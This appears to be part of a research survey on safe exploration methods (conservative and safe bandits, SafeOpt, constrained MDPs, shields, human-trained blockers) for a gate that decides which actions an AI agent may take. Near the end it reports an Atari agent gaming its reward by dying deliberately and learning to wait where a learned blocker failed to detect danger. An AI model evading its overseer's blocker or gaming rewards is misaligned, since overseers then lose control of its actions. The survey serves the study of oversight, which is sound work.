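If the agent's ordinary work earns too little, the company can contribute a fixed sum. Cheng's method includes such a reserve, which the algorithm may lose even if the baseline earns nothing. A reserve of $1,500 would pay for the $500 case immediately. Cheng points out that a larger reserve permits a larger loss but is no evidence that an action is safe. The method also needs a fallback known not to lose anything, and must stop if it has none.

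*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't use a percentage budget. Its expected total loss relative to the baseline grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. But the baseline must try every arm with some positive probability. Without this condition, keeping losses so low can force regret to grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds. A baseline that never permits a deletion fails the condition, so the company would have to start exploring before it could use the method.

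In their model, an action can combine several arms, and the baseline needs to have tried each arm but not each combination. This would help if an agent's plan were risky only because of its separate steps. However, the model assumes that a plan's loss is the sum of the losses from its steps. Reading a confidential file and emailing a contractor may each be harmless, but an agent that does one and then the other could leak the file.

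The company must also decide when to spend its budget. *SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, 2026) studies how to find the best of many options before total losses against a baseline reach a limit. Its algorithm tries all the options, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest. Trials lose the most at the beginning, when bad options are still included, so the algorithm can use more of the budget early. The strongest version of this rule, with eight options, gives the three phases 57%, 29% and 14% of the budget. Any trial that beats the baseline adds to the remaining budget.

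In one simulation, this approach found the best option 93% of the time, compared with 53% when each phase got an equal share of the budget. It also did better on data from online advertising and the *New Yorker* caption contest, although using too much of the budget early sometimes hurt. In the caption contest, a bad trial means showing someone an unfunny caption.

Nouli and colleagues count the losses that actually occur, and their algorithm can enforce the limit because no single trial can lose more than 1. It ends each phase early enough that at least 1 remains in the budget before the final trial. A gate could do the same by permitting a trial only if the remaining budget covers the largest possible loss. If nobody knows that maximum, nobody can work out how much the gate should hold back.

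### Can one person's loss be paid for by everyone else's gain?

The main objection to these methods is that they limit only total losses. Suppose the agent works for 500 days without exploring, saves the company $100,000 and builds up a budget of $10,000. It then deletes the only copy of a document that a customer needed for an insurance claim, and the customer loses $10,000. The company is still within its limit, because the total is 90% of what the baseline would have earned. But the customer may have received none of the earlier savings.

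The allowed harm also grows with time. If the agent had worked for 1,000 days before its first loss, the same rule would have permitted a loss of $20,000 from a single action. A company could prevent this by making unspent budget expire. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's irreversibility budget avoids the problem because useful work by the agents doesn't increase it. The conservative bandits in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) apply the percentage limit to each round, so earlier gains can't offset a later loss.

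One reply is that companies offset gains against losses all the time, and that a budget at least ensures they have earned enough to compensate the people they harm. That is a good reason to keep a budget if the company pays those people. But the constraint doesn't require the company to do so, and money can't fully compensate for some losses, such as the exposure of a medical record.

Another problem is that most of these guarantees concern average rewards. If one in 1,000 deletions of a certain kind causes a $10,000 loss, the average loss is $10 per deletion. Conservative UCB's constraint counts $10 for each deletion, including the one that costs $10,000. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies the constraint to the rewards actually received. This protects the company better against large total losses, but it doesn't protect the person who suffers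 the $10,000 loss.

The guarantees also depend on how large the losses can be. Wu and colleagues assume that average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that individual rewards are rarely far from the average, roughly as in a bell curve. The deletions in the previous section have heavy-tailed losses, which violate this assumption. Their early results usually look profitable even though the deletions lose money on average. An algorithm that assumed bell-curve noise could add the apparent gain to its budget and use it to permit more deletions.

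The simple version assumes that each action's consequences end with its round. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions have lasting effects, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget right away.

### Harms that suit a budget

A loss budget works best when a company bears the losses itself, knows the largest one possible and finds out quickly what happened. It makes sense to add up losses such as wasted computing time, a delayed report or a deleted file that an employee can restore in an hour, because they are interchangeable. A budget is a poor way to control leaked secrets, physical injuries or the destruction of a customer's only copy of something, because a total doesn't show who was harmed or whether the harm can be undone.

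The customer-service agent that can issue refunds of up to $50 is a good candidate. Suppose its ordinary work saves the company $1,000 a week and α is 0.05, which adds $50 a week to the budget. By the same rough calculation as for deletions, a new class of refunds would need a budget of about $150, or three weeks' worth, if every refund proved justified. If one proved unjustified, the budget needed would rise to about $240, and the gate might have to wait another two weeks before permitting more.

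## Can a gate explore while keeping every permission within a safety limit?

*Safe bandit* methods limit the harm from each action separately, so a gate can't offset a harmful permission with gains from other work, as it could with a loss budget. The gate doesn't know in advance which actions meet the limit, so it permits only those it can show from the evidence, with high probability, to be within it. These actions form the *safe set*, and the gate explores to enlarge it.

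The limit usually applies to an action's average harm, not to what happens on one occasion. If the limit is a 5% chance of harm, a gate can correctly certify a class of deletions that causes harm 4% of the time, and some customers will still lose records.

### Starting with small actions

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, present an algorithm called Safe-LUCB for actions that come in degrees, such as the prices a power company sets to manage demand. An action is a list of numbers x, and it is safe if

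μᵀBx ≤ c

The company knows the limit c and the matrix B but not the weights μ, which also determine the action's average cost, μᵀx. The algorithm observes only a noisy measurement of the cost and uses it to estimate the weights.

A simpler example has only one unknown. Suppose an agent deletes old records every night, and the company will accept an average of $10 of harm a night. Each deletion does μ dollars of harm on average. The company doesn't know μ but is sure that it is at most $1.

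In the first phase, Safe-LUCB chooses at random among actions that would be safe for every possible μ. In the example, this means deleting up to 10 records a night. In the second phase, it repeats these steps:

1. Estimate μ from the results so far.
2. Calculate a *confidence region*, the set of values of μ that are still plausible.
3. Find the actions that would be safe for every value in that region.
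4. Choose the one with the lowest plausible cost.

If the data show that μ is at most $0.20, the agent can delete 50 records a night. With high probability, the true μ stays inside the region throughout the run, in which case every action the algorithm takes is safe.

The regret depends on the *safety gap*, which is how far the harm from the best safe action falls below the limit. Suppose the true value of μ is 10 cents, so deleting up to 100 records a night stays within the $10 limit. If only 60 are worth deleting, the best action does $6 of harm on average and the gap is $4. Once the upper bound on μ falls below about 17 cents, the safe set includes that action and caution adds no further regret. But if the best safe action is to delete 100, the gap is zero. The upper bound always stays a little above 10 cents, so the agent keeps deleting slightly too few.

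Amani and colleagues prove that if the gap is positive and the algorithm knows its size, regret over T rounds has a bound that grows like T^(1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the gap is zero or unknown, their bound grows like T^(2/3), partly because the random phase has to be much longer. For a million rounds, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants as well. They left open whether a better algorithm could improve on T^(2/3) when the gap is zero. In a simulation, a version that estimates the gap as it runs did better than one that assumes the gap is zero.

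A gate could use this method to set quantities, such as how many records an agent may delete or how much it may spend. But the company needs a reliable upper bound on the harm before using the method. If the company knew only that deleting a record does at most $200,000 of harm on average, even one deletion could exceed the $10 limit, so the gate couldn't try any deletions in the random phase.

### Blending a safe action with an exploratory one

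Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, explore by blending a safe action with a random one:

(1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × exploratory action

The algorithm keeps ρ small enough that the blend stays within the limit even if the exploratory action is as bad as possible. In the simulation, the baseline's reward was 2.24 per round, and the limit allowed a drop of 20%, or 0.448. The rewards of any two actions could differ by at most 2, so ρ was 0.448/2, or 0.224.

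Blending here means changing the action itself. In a medical trial, every patient would receive mostly the standard treatment with a little of the new one, rather than 22% of patients receiving the new treatment alone. A gate could blend a $50 refund with a $150 one by allowing $70, but it can't blend blocking a deletion with permitting it.

As results come in, the algorithm replaces the baseline in the blend with better actions that it has certified. It also plays the best-looking action whenever there is enough data and that action's lower confidence bound is above the limit. The algorithm's regret grows like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. In 250 simulated runs, it never broke the limit on average reward, but it had higher regret at first than Kazerouni and colleagues' algorithm, which limits only the running total and broke the per-round limit early on.

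Khezeli and Bitar set the limit a fixed amount below the baseline. A percentage budget would allow no exploration if the baseline is to block everything and earn nothing. With a fixed amount, a gate could still explore, for example by allowing an average loss of up to $10 per action.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reduces the number of rounds that rely on the baseline from about √T to about log T, but it returns to a percentage limit and assumes that the baseline always earns some reward.

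### Growing the safe set from neighbor to neighbor

Even if actions don't come in degrees, a gate can use evidence about one action to certify others like it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) does this with an algorithm called SafeOpt. It needs at least one action that is safe from the start, called the *seed*, and a limit L on how quickly safety can change between similar actions.

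Suppose every action x has a safety score f(x), which must be at least h. Let ℓ(x) be the lower confidence bound on that score and d(x, x′) the distance between two actions. Once x is in the safe set, SafeOpt also certifies x′ if

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

x must be safe by a large enough margin that x′ would still be safe if the score fell as fast as possible between x and x′.

Take deletions of records of different ages. The company will accept a 5% chance of harm, and it assumes that the chance changes by at most 2 percentage points per year of age. The true rates, which it doesn't know, are these:

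| Age of record | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% |
| 8 years | 0% |
| 6 years | 3% |
| 5 years | 5% |
| 4 years | 7% |
| 3 years | 5% |
| 2 years | 3% |
| 1 year | 1% |

The company's lawyers confirm that ten-year-old records are safe to delete, so these records form the seed set. After 300 harmless deletions, the rule of three puts the upper bound on their harm rate at 1%. That is 4 points below the 5% limit, which is enough margin for the gate to certify records two years younger. After 300 harmless deletions of eight-year-old records, the gate can certify six-year-old ones. Deleting six-year-old records does harm 3% of the time, so even unlimited evidence about them leaves a margin of only 2 points, enough to certify records one year younger. At age five there is no margin left, and the safe set stops growing.

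SafeOpt usually needs fewer trials than this because it pools evidence from similar actions using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates each action's score and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it tries the most uncertain of the safe actions that might either be the best available or enlarge the safe set. Enlarging the set matters because an action at its edge may score poorly but lead to better ones. In simulations, a version that always tried the most promising safe action sometimes got stuck.

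Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on movie ratings, counting a recommendation as safe if the user rated it at least as high as the average movie. For one user who loved *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all safe: *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*. The fourth recommendation from an algorithm with no safety limit was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user disliked. SafeOpt also stayed almost entirely within the limit on data from electrical stimulation of injured rats' spinal cords, where bad settings can be painful.

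*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to several separate limits and used it to tune a small drone's controls. A gate could similarly have one limit for lost data and another for leaked data, and certify an action only if it met both.

### Safe actions it can't reach

Deleting one- or two-year-old records would also be within the 5% limit, perhaps because the company still has copies elsewhere. But SafeOpt can never establish this, because it would have to get there from the older records through ages three to five, where it can't certify any deletions. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same seed, the same smoothness assumption and imperfect measurements could certify an action beyond the reachable set. The company would need other evidence to establish a second seed among the younger records.

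For the same reason, SafeOpt can't certify a class of actions unlike any it has seen. Suppose the gate has a long record of safe deletions and the agent proposes to send customer data to an outside analyst. A cautious company would treat the two as far apart, and the safety margin from the deletions would be much too small to cover that distance. If the company treats them as close together, it has assumed that evidence about one applies to the other.

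That assumption can be dangerous. If the company had assumed that the rate of harm changes by at most half a percentage point per year of age, the algorithm would have certified every record down to age two as safe to delete after the first 300 deletions. That includes four-year-old records, and deleting those does harm 7% of the time. The algorithm would still have reported that it was following its safety rule.

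Newer versions still start from assumptions about what is safe. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) assumes that at least one setting is known to be safe at the start. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) builds the safe set directly from assumed limits on measurement noise and on how quickly outcomes change as settings change. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes mobile phone networks, exploration ends when the algorithm can find no new safe settings and no possible improvement.

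These assumptions are easier to defend for a car or a phone network, because engineers often know roughly how much a small adjustment can change the outcome. Nearly identical agent commands can have very different effects. One extra space in a delete command can make it erase a whole disk instead of one folder. A gate would need to measure the distance between actions by their consequences, such as what an action can reach and whether anyone can undo it, but these are often uncertain.

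### Permitting whatever might be safe

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) presents an algorithm that permits an action until there is strong evidence that it is unsafe. The algorithm doesn't need a starting set of actions known to be safe or assume that similar actions have similar risks, but it permits some unsafe actions.

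They call the method *doubly optimistic* because it gives each arm the benefit of the doubt about both its risk and its reward:

1. Try every arm once.
2. Calculate a lower confidence bound on each arm's risk and an upper confidence bound on its reward.
3. Set aside every arm whose lower bound on risk is above the tolerated level, α.
4. Play the remaining arm with the highest upper bound on reward, then return to step 2.

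Blocking can be one of the arms, with no risk and no reward.

Suppose α is 5% and a class of actions really does harm 15% of the time. It also brings a larger benefit than any safe class, so the algorithm will keep choosing it until the evidence of danger is strong enough. Over T rounds, the main term in the bound on the expected number of unsafe plays is

log T / d(ν‖α)

where ν is the true risk and d measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates:

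d(ν‖α) = ν log(ν/α) + (1 − ν) log((1 − ν)/(1 − α))

With natural logarithms, d is about 0.070 here. For a million rounds, log T is about 13.8, which gives about 197 unsafe plays and some 30 harms. If the true risk were 5%, the chance of seeing a harm rate of 15% or more in 197 plays would be at most about one in a million. The algorithm makes that many unsafe plays because it continues until its evidence is roughly that strong.

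Because the bound is logarithmic, running for a billion rounds instead of a million raises the main term only from 197 to 295. The true risk makes much more difference:

| True risk (limit 5%) | Unsafe plays in a million rounds | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 13,900 | about 840 |
| 10% | 669 | 67 |
| 15% | 197 | 30 |
| 50% | 17 | 8 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

The algorithm drops very dangerous classes quickly, but classes just over the limit can last a long time. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug trial using real data on an arthritis treatment. In that data, 20.9% of patients on a 150 mg dose had infections. They set the limit at 21%. With a limit of 20%, they expected to need 100,000 patients just to cut that dose's share of treatments to a third.

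They also show that any algorithm that learns well on every problem of this kind must, in the long run, play this unsafe arm about as often as the formula predicts. SafeOpt avoids these unsafe trials by permanently excluding some safe actions. Without assumptions like SafeOpt's, a gate must either permit some unsafe actions or permanently block some safe ones.

Whether 30 harms are acceptable depends on their severity. If each is a $20 refund to a customer who wasn't entitled to it, they cost $600 in total. For rarer and worse harms, the limit would be much lower and the method would need many more plays. With a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 and a true risk of 1 in 1,000, the main term is about 9,850 plays, which would cause about 10 harms. At $200,000 each, those harms would cost $2 million.

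The algorithm's first step, trying every arm once, is also a problem for a gate. That step is reasonable for five doses of a drug that have already passed earlier tests, but a gate that did the same would let an agent delete a production database once and email customers' passwords to a stranger once. The company would have to exclude such actions first, using knowledge that the algorithm doesn't have.

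### Limits on the average of a random choice

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) applies the limit to a randomized policy instead of to each action. In every round, the algorithm chooses a probability for each action, and the average risk, weighted by those probabilities, must stay below a limit τ. The algorithm may therefore take an action whose risk is above τ if it gives enough probability to safer ones.

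They assume that there is one safe arm whose risk, c₀, is known and below τ. (They also show how to estimate c₀ if it isn't known.) With K arms, regret over T rounds is at most of order

√(KT) / (τ − c₀)

leaving out logarithmic factors. The further the safe arm is below the limit, the more room there is to explore. Blocking suits a gate well here, because its risk is usually close to zero.

This approach can also explore an entirely unfamiliar class, without relying on similar actions or a smoothness assumption. If the limit is 5%, the gate can permit each request in the class with a probability of 1 in 20 and block it otherwise. Even if every permitted action did harm, the average risk per request would be 5%.

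However, a limit on average risk can still allow actions that are certain to cause harm. Chen and colleagues give an example with two arms. The first has a reward of 0.5 and never causes harm, while the second has a reward of 1 and always causes harm. With a 5% limit on average risk, the best policy plays the harmful arm 5% of the time, forever. Over a million rounds, this causes 50,000 harms and raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.525. If the limit applied to each arm, the doubly optimistic algorithm would try the harmful arm about five times and then drop it.

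The algorithm keeps playing the arm after it has identified it as harmful, because the average limit allows this, so those 50,000 harms don't result from learning.

Limits on average risk can lead to unnecessary harm even when the best policy uses only one safe arm. Chen and colleagues simulated four arms over 50,000 rounds, with a safe arm giving the best reward. Their algorithm played the unsafe arm about 550 times, while Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm and another designed for a limit on total risk each played it at least 8,000 times.

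An average limit allows a higher total reward than a limit on each action, as Pacchiano and colleagues note, but individual actions can exceed it. Newer guarantees often involve the same trade-off. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) requires the policy to meet its limit in every round, but only on average over the policy's random choices, and it assumes access to a policy that stays below the limit by some margin. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, warns that a budget for expected harm doesn't guarantee safety on any individual run.

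### What "with high probability" covers

Like a loss budget, a limit on each action's average loss can allow large individual losses. An action with a 5% chance of losing $10,000 meets a $600 limit because its average loss is $500. *Safety by Design* (2026) instead requires the actual loss to stay below the limit with a chosen probability. At 99%, this action fails because it exceeds $600 one time in 20. But an action that lost $10,000 only once in 1,000 uses would meet the requirement, and so would one that lost $10 million equally rarely. The method also assumes that doing nothing is always safe.

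The chance of error can also add up over many rounds, because Khezeli and Bitar's guarantee applies to each round separately. If every round were allowed a 5% chance of breaking the limit, a gate could break it in up to 50 of every 1,000 rounds on average. In their simulation, they therefore reduced the allowed chance of error quickly enough to keep the total at or below 10%, however long the run lasted.

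*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) has a similar requirement for learning from people's judgments, a common way of training language models. Its method keeps every policy it tries within the limits with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T rounds. If δ is one in a million, this probability is at least 99.9% over 1,000 rounds. If δ is 1%, the guaranteed probability falls to zero by round 100.

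These probabilities also depend on the method's other assumptions. A gate may report 99.9% confidence that an action is safe, but that confidence may be misplaced if its measure of similarity is wrong. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to assume that the user has chosen the right kind of statistical model. Its method uses data from a safe policy to decide how far an untested policy may depart from the safe one, given the user's tolerance for risk. The paper's experiments range from answering questions to designing biological molecules. This approach could help a gate that already permits some deletions decide how quickly to permit more, but it could not help a gate that has always blocked them.

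### If the risks change

Most of these methods assume that an action's average risk stays fixed, but a software change or a planted instruction can raise it. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret and average constraint violation will both shrink toward zero if the constraints can change arbitrarily.

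Their own algorithms do worse as the total amount of change, C, increases. If the algorithm sees results only for the actions it takes, then over T rounds the bound on violations is √T + C and the bound on regret is √T + C√T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose an attack raises one action's risk by 50 percentage points for 1,000 of a million rounds (0.1%), so C is 500. The bound on violations rises from about 1,000 to 1,500, but the bound on regret rises from about 1,000 to 501,000, which is about half of the largest possible regret.

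A gate would also have to detect the change. If it certified a class of deletions last year, its confidence bounds may be so narrow that only many new harms would widen them. The company could discard old evidence whenever the software changes, but the safe set would then shrink back toward the seed.

### Raising a limit gradually

Methods that enlarge a safe set are most promising for permissions that a company can increase in small steps. Suppose a customer-service agent has issued 300 refunds of $50, all of them justified. The upper bound on the share of unjustified refunds is about 1%, so the average loss is at most $0.50 per refund. The company will accept an average loss of up to $3 per refund, and it assumes that each extra $10 raises the unjustified share by at most one percentage point. At $70, the share would be at most 3% and the average loss at most $2.10, so the gate can permit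 refunds of that size. At $80, the average loss could be $3.20, so the gate can't permit those refunds without more evidence.

The assumption could still be wrong. If larger refunds attract fraud and one in ten $70 refunds is unjustified, the average loss will be $7 per refund, more than twice the limit, until the gate has enough evidence to stop permitting them. But the company will lose no more than $70 on any one refund, and it can lower the maximum again the same day.

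## How does reinforcement learning explore when actions have lasting effects?

Bandit methods treat each request as independent of earlier actions, but an agent's action can change what its next action does. Suppose the agent that maintains the customer database deletes a backup file to free disk space. No records are lost, because the live database still holds them all. Later that night, the agent proposes to delete the records that nobody has touched for seven years. The gate has permitted 300 such deletions without serious harm, because whenever somebody needed a deleted record, an employee restored it from the backup that the agent has now deleted.

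*Reinforcement learning* is the study of learning by trial and error when actions have lasting effects. Researchers usually describe such situations as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, the benefit or harm of each action, and the probability that the action leads to each next state. The benefit or harm and the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

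Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will need the old records. Restoring them from the backup costs $20, and losing them for good costs $10,000.

| State | Action | Benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup exists | Delete the backup | $5 | $0 |
| Backup exists | Delete the records | $20 | $1 |
| No backup | Delete the records | $20 | $500 |

If the gate ignores the state and has only ever seen deletions with a backup in place, it will permit both actions. Each looks profitable, but an agent that deletes the backup and then the records loses $475 on average. In an MDP, the value of an action therefore includes what happens afterwards:

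Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here r is the immediate benefit minus the harm, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and V is the expected total from there on. If the agent is going to delete the records, deleting the backup first is worth $5 − $480 = −$475. The gate should therefore block the backup deletion, even though that step does no harm itself. The agent can then delete the records for an expected gain of $19. If the gate blocked the record deletion instead, the gain would be only $5.

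*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) shows with a small counterexample that a list of forbidden states or actions isn't always enough. A safe policy and an unsafe one can take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do next. For example, deleting a backup is fine if the agent will leave the original records alone.

### Limits on a whole episode

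A *constrained MDP* limits the expected harm over an entire episode, such as one night's work. If c₁, …, c_L are the harms from the L steps, the policy must satisfy

E[c₁ + … + c_L] ≤ α

If the limit is $10 a night, an agent that always deletes the backup and then the records far exceeds it. But an agent that does this on one night in 100, and keeps the backup on the others, has an expected harm of about $6, which is within the limit.

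An algorithm may break the limit many times during training before it produces a policy that meets it. Many algorithms guarantee only that the total excess harm over T episodes grows no faster than about √T. Ignoring constants, that could mean 1,000 units of harm above the limit over a million episodes. This is acceptable for a simulated robot, but a deployed gate could harm customers while it learns. A *hard constraint* requires the policy to meet the limit in every episode, including during learning.

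The latest result on hard constraints comes from Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*. Their algorithm needs a baseline policy whose expected harm, β, is known to be below the limit. In each episode it does the following:

1. Choose a promising new policy.
2. Calculate the highest expected harm, w, that the new policy could plausibly cause.
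3. If w is above α, play the baseline with probability (w − α)/(w − β) and the new policy otherwise.

Suppose the limit on expected harm is $10 a night, the baseline does $4 of harm and the new policy might do $100. The algorithm uses the baseline on 15 nights out of 16, which keeps the expected harm at $10. Once the data show that the new policy does at most $20 of harm, the algorithm can use it on 6 nights out of 16.

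This is slow if the baseline is only just within the limit. Let d be the baseline's margin and ρ the largest margin that any policy could achieve. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first looks for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, while still meeting the constraint, and then uses it as the new baseline. Over T episodes, its regret is at most of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ)

and no algorithm that meets the constraint can do much better. If T is a million, d is 0.01 and ρ is 0.1, this comes to 11,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The earlier algorithm they built on had a bound of 10 million, which their new analysis reduces to 100,000.

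A gate that can block everything without causing harm already has the largest possible margin, so it doesn't need to search for a better baseline. The search matters more when stopping the agent's work does harm, such as when the agent keeps a hospital's servers running.

Like Pacchiano and colleagues' limit on average risk, this constraint allows large harms on individual occasions. On the one night in 16 when the new policy runs, it may do $100 of expected harm.

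### Exploring only where there is a way back

Zuo and Stradi's model also starts every episode from the same state, but if an agent destroys a customer's records on Monday, they will still be missing on Tuesday. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) make resetting part of the problem. In their method, each trial must stay safe with high probability and end somewhere from which a reset is possible. They point out that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only in the early phases, before irreversible reactions occur. Drones are usually easier to reset.

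Moldovan and Abbeel had already defined safety in terms of the ability to return. Most exploration algorithms assume that an MDP is *ergodic*, which in their paper means that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A crashed helicopter can't take off again, so they require a policy to be *δ-safe*, meaning that whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return to its home state with probability at least δ.

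The agent must also know the way back. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a route home always exists, but the agent can't tell which of two exits leads to it. Similarly, a company might have a good backup on one of two disks but not know which, and restoring from the wrong one would ruin the database.

Finding the δ-safe policies is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They calculate the best way home from each state, then choose the most informative exploration that keeps the estimated chance of return high enough. They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometers of Mars.

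| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The rover that wasn't required to keep a way back learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring a way back can therefore improve exploration as well as safety. But the rover learned the most when it accepted up to a 30% chance of being unable to return, and it couldn't explore at all when it had to be certain of returning.

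### Growing a safe region on a grid

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined this idea with SafeOpt's method of certifying one action from evidence about similar ones. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets an agent enter a state only if three conditions hold:

- The evidence certifies that the state is safe.
- The agent can reach it in one step from a state it may already visit.
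- From there, the agent can get back through certified states.

Consider a rover on this grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| D | E | F |

The rover starts at A and can move between neighboring squares in both directions, with two exceptions. It can slide down a ledge from B to C but can't climb back up, and D is a hole that it can enter but never leave. Each square has a safety score, which changes by at most 1 between neighbors, and the rover may only enter squares that score at least 0. Suppose the rover measures scores exactly and finds that A, B and E each score 1. Their neighbors are then certified, because they must score at least 0.

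| Square measured | Newly certified as safe | Certified but no safe way back | Squares the rover may visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | D | A, B |
| B | C, E | C, D | A, B, E |
| E | F | D | A, B, C, E, F |

Measuring B shows that C is safe, but the rover still can't go there because the only way out is through F, which it hasn't certified. Measuring E certifies F, which opens a route from C through F to E. The rover may then enter C, even though it has never been to F. D stays off limits permanently because, although it is safe in itself, a rover that went in would never explore anything else.

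In the database case, C is like deleting records when a backup exists but nobody has tested it. Once an employee has restored a few records from the backup, the gate has evidence that the deletion can be reversed and can permit it. D is like upgrading the database to a format that the old software can't read. The upgrade may work perfectly, but the company can't reverse it.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. In a simulation on a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars, it explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version without the return requirement got stuck, and one without the safety limit attempted an unsafe move. The simulation used narrower safety margins than the proof requires. The proof also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads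 and that similar states are similarly safe. Both assumptions are doubtful for a software agent.

Like SafeOpt, SafeMDP can't cross an unsafe region to reach a safe one beyond it. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, overcome this limit by monitoring each experiment as it runs. Their algorithm first learns which states a backup controller can recover from. It then tries controllers that may be unsafe, and switches to the backup if the system is about to leave those states. They tested it on a pendulum attached to a rotating arm.

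A gate could do something similar during a long data migration by stopping the migration halfway and restoring the original tables. It couldn't do this with an email, because there is no time to intervene between sending and delivery.

### Shields computed from a written rule

If engineers can state the safety rule precisely, they may be able to compute in advance which actions to block. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds". An algorithm then treats safety as a game that the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule, and assumes the environment makes the moves that are worst for the agent. The resulting *shield* blocks every action that leads to a state from which the environment could force a loss.

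The shield therefore has to plan ahead. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before it reaches the edge. For the database, the rule might be that the company never loses its last copy of a record. Suppose a scheduled job, which the agent doesn't control, deletes old records every Sunday. Without a backup, that job would delete the last copy. So the shield will block the agent from deleting the backup on Friday, even though the original records still exist then.

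Within these limits the agent can explore freely, and the guarantee holds however badly it behaves. But the guarantee depends on the simplified model of the environment from which the algorithm computed the shield. If the model leaves out the Sunday job, the shield will permit the backup deletion. If it includes dangers that don't exist, the shield will block harmless actions forever, because the method never revises the model from experience and so doesn't help the gate find its own false blocks.

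More recent research has made shields more flexible. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with safety rules that change, and cites work extending shields to groups of agents and to agents that observe their surroundings only partly or after a delay.

### A blocker trained on human decisions

People can often recognize a dangerous action even when nobody can write a rule that identifies it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn three Atari games and blocked every action that would have caused a "catastrophe". After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, called the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking.

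| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without any oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Another group of agents received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked their actions. These agents learned to cause fewer catastrophes but never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because the agent gradually forgot how bad a catastrophe was and had to cause another one to relearn it.

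Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of level 1. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

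They also estimated how much human time the method needs:

time = seconds per label × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, a person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame and one frame in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the 120 examples of catastrophes that the blocker needed took a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, and only one frame in 100,000 contained one, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A company that trained a gate this way would face the same problem, because a well-behaved agent rarely proposes the actions that the gate most needs to recognize.

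The human overseer labels every action, including the blocked ones, by deciding whether to allow it. These labels record the overseer's judgment rather than the action's outcome, so the blocker would also learn to block safe actions that the overseer blocked by mistake.

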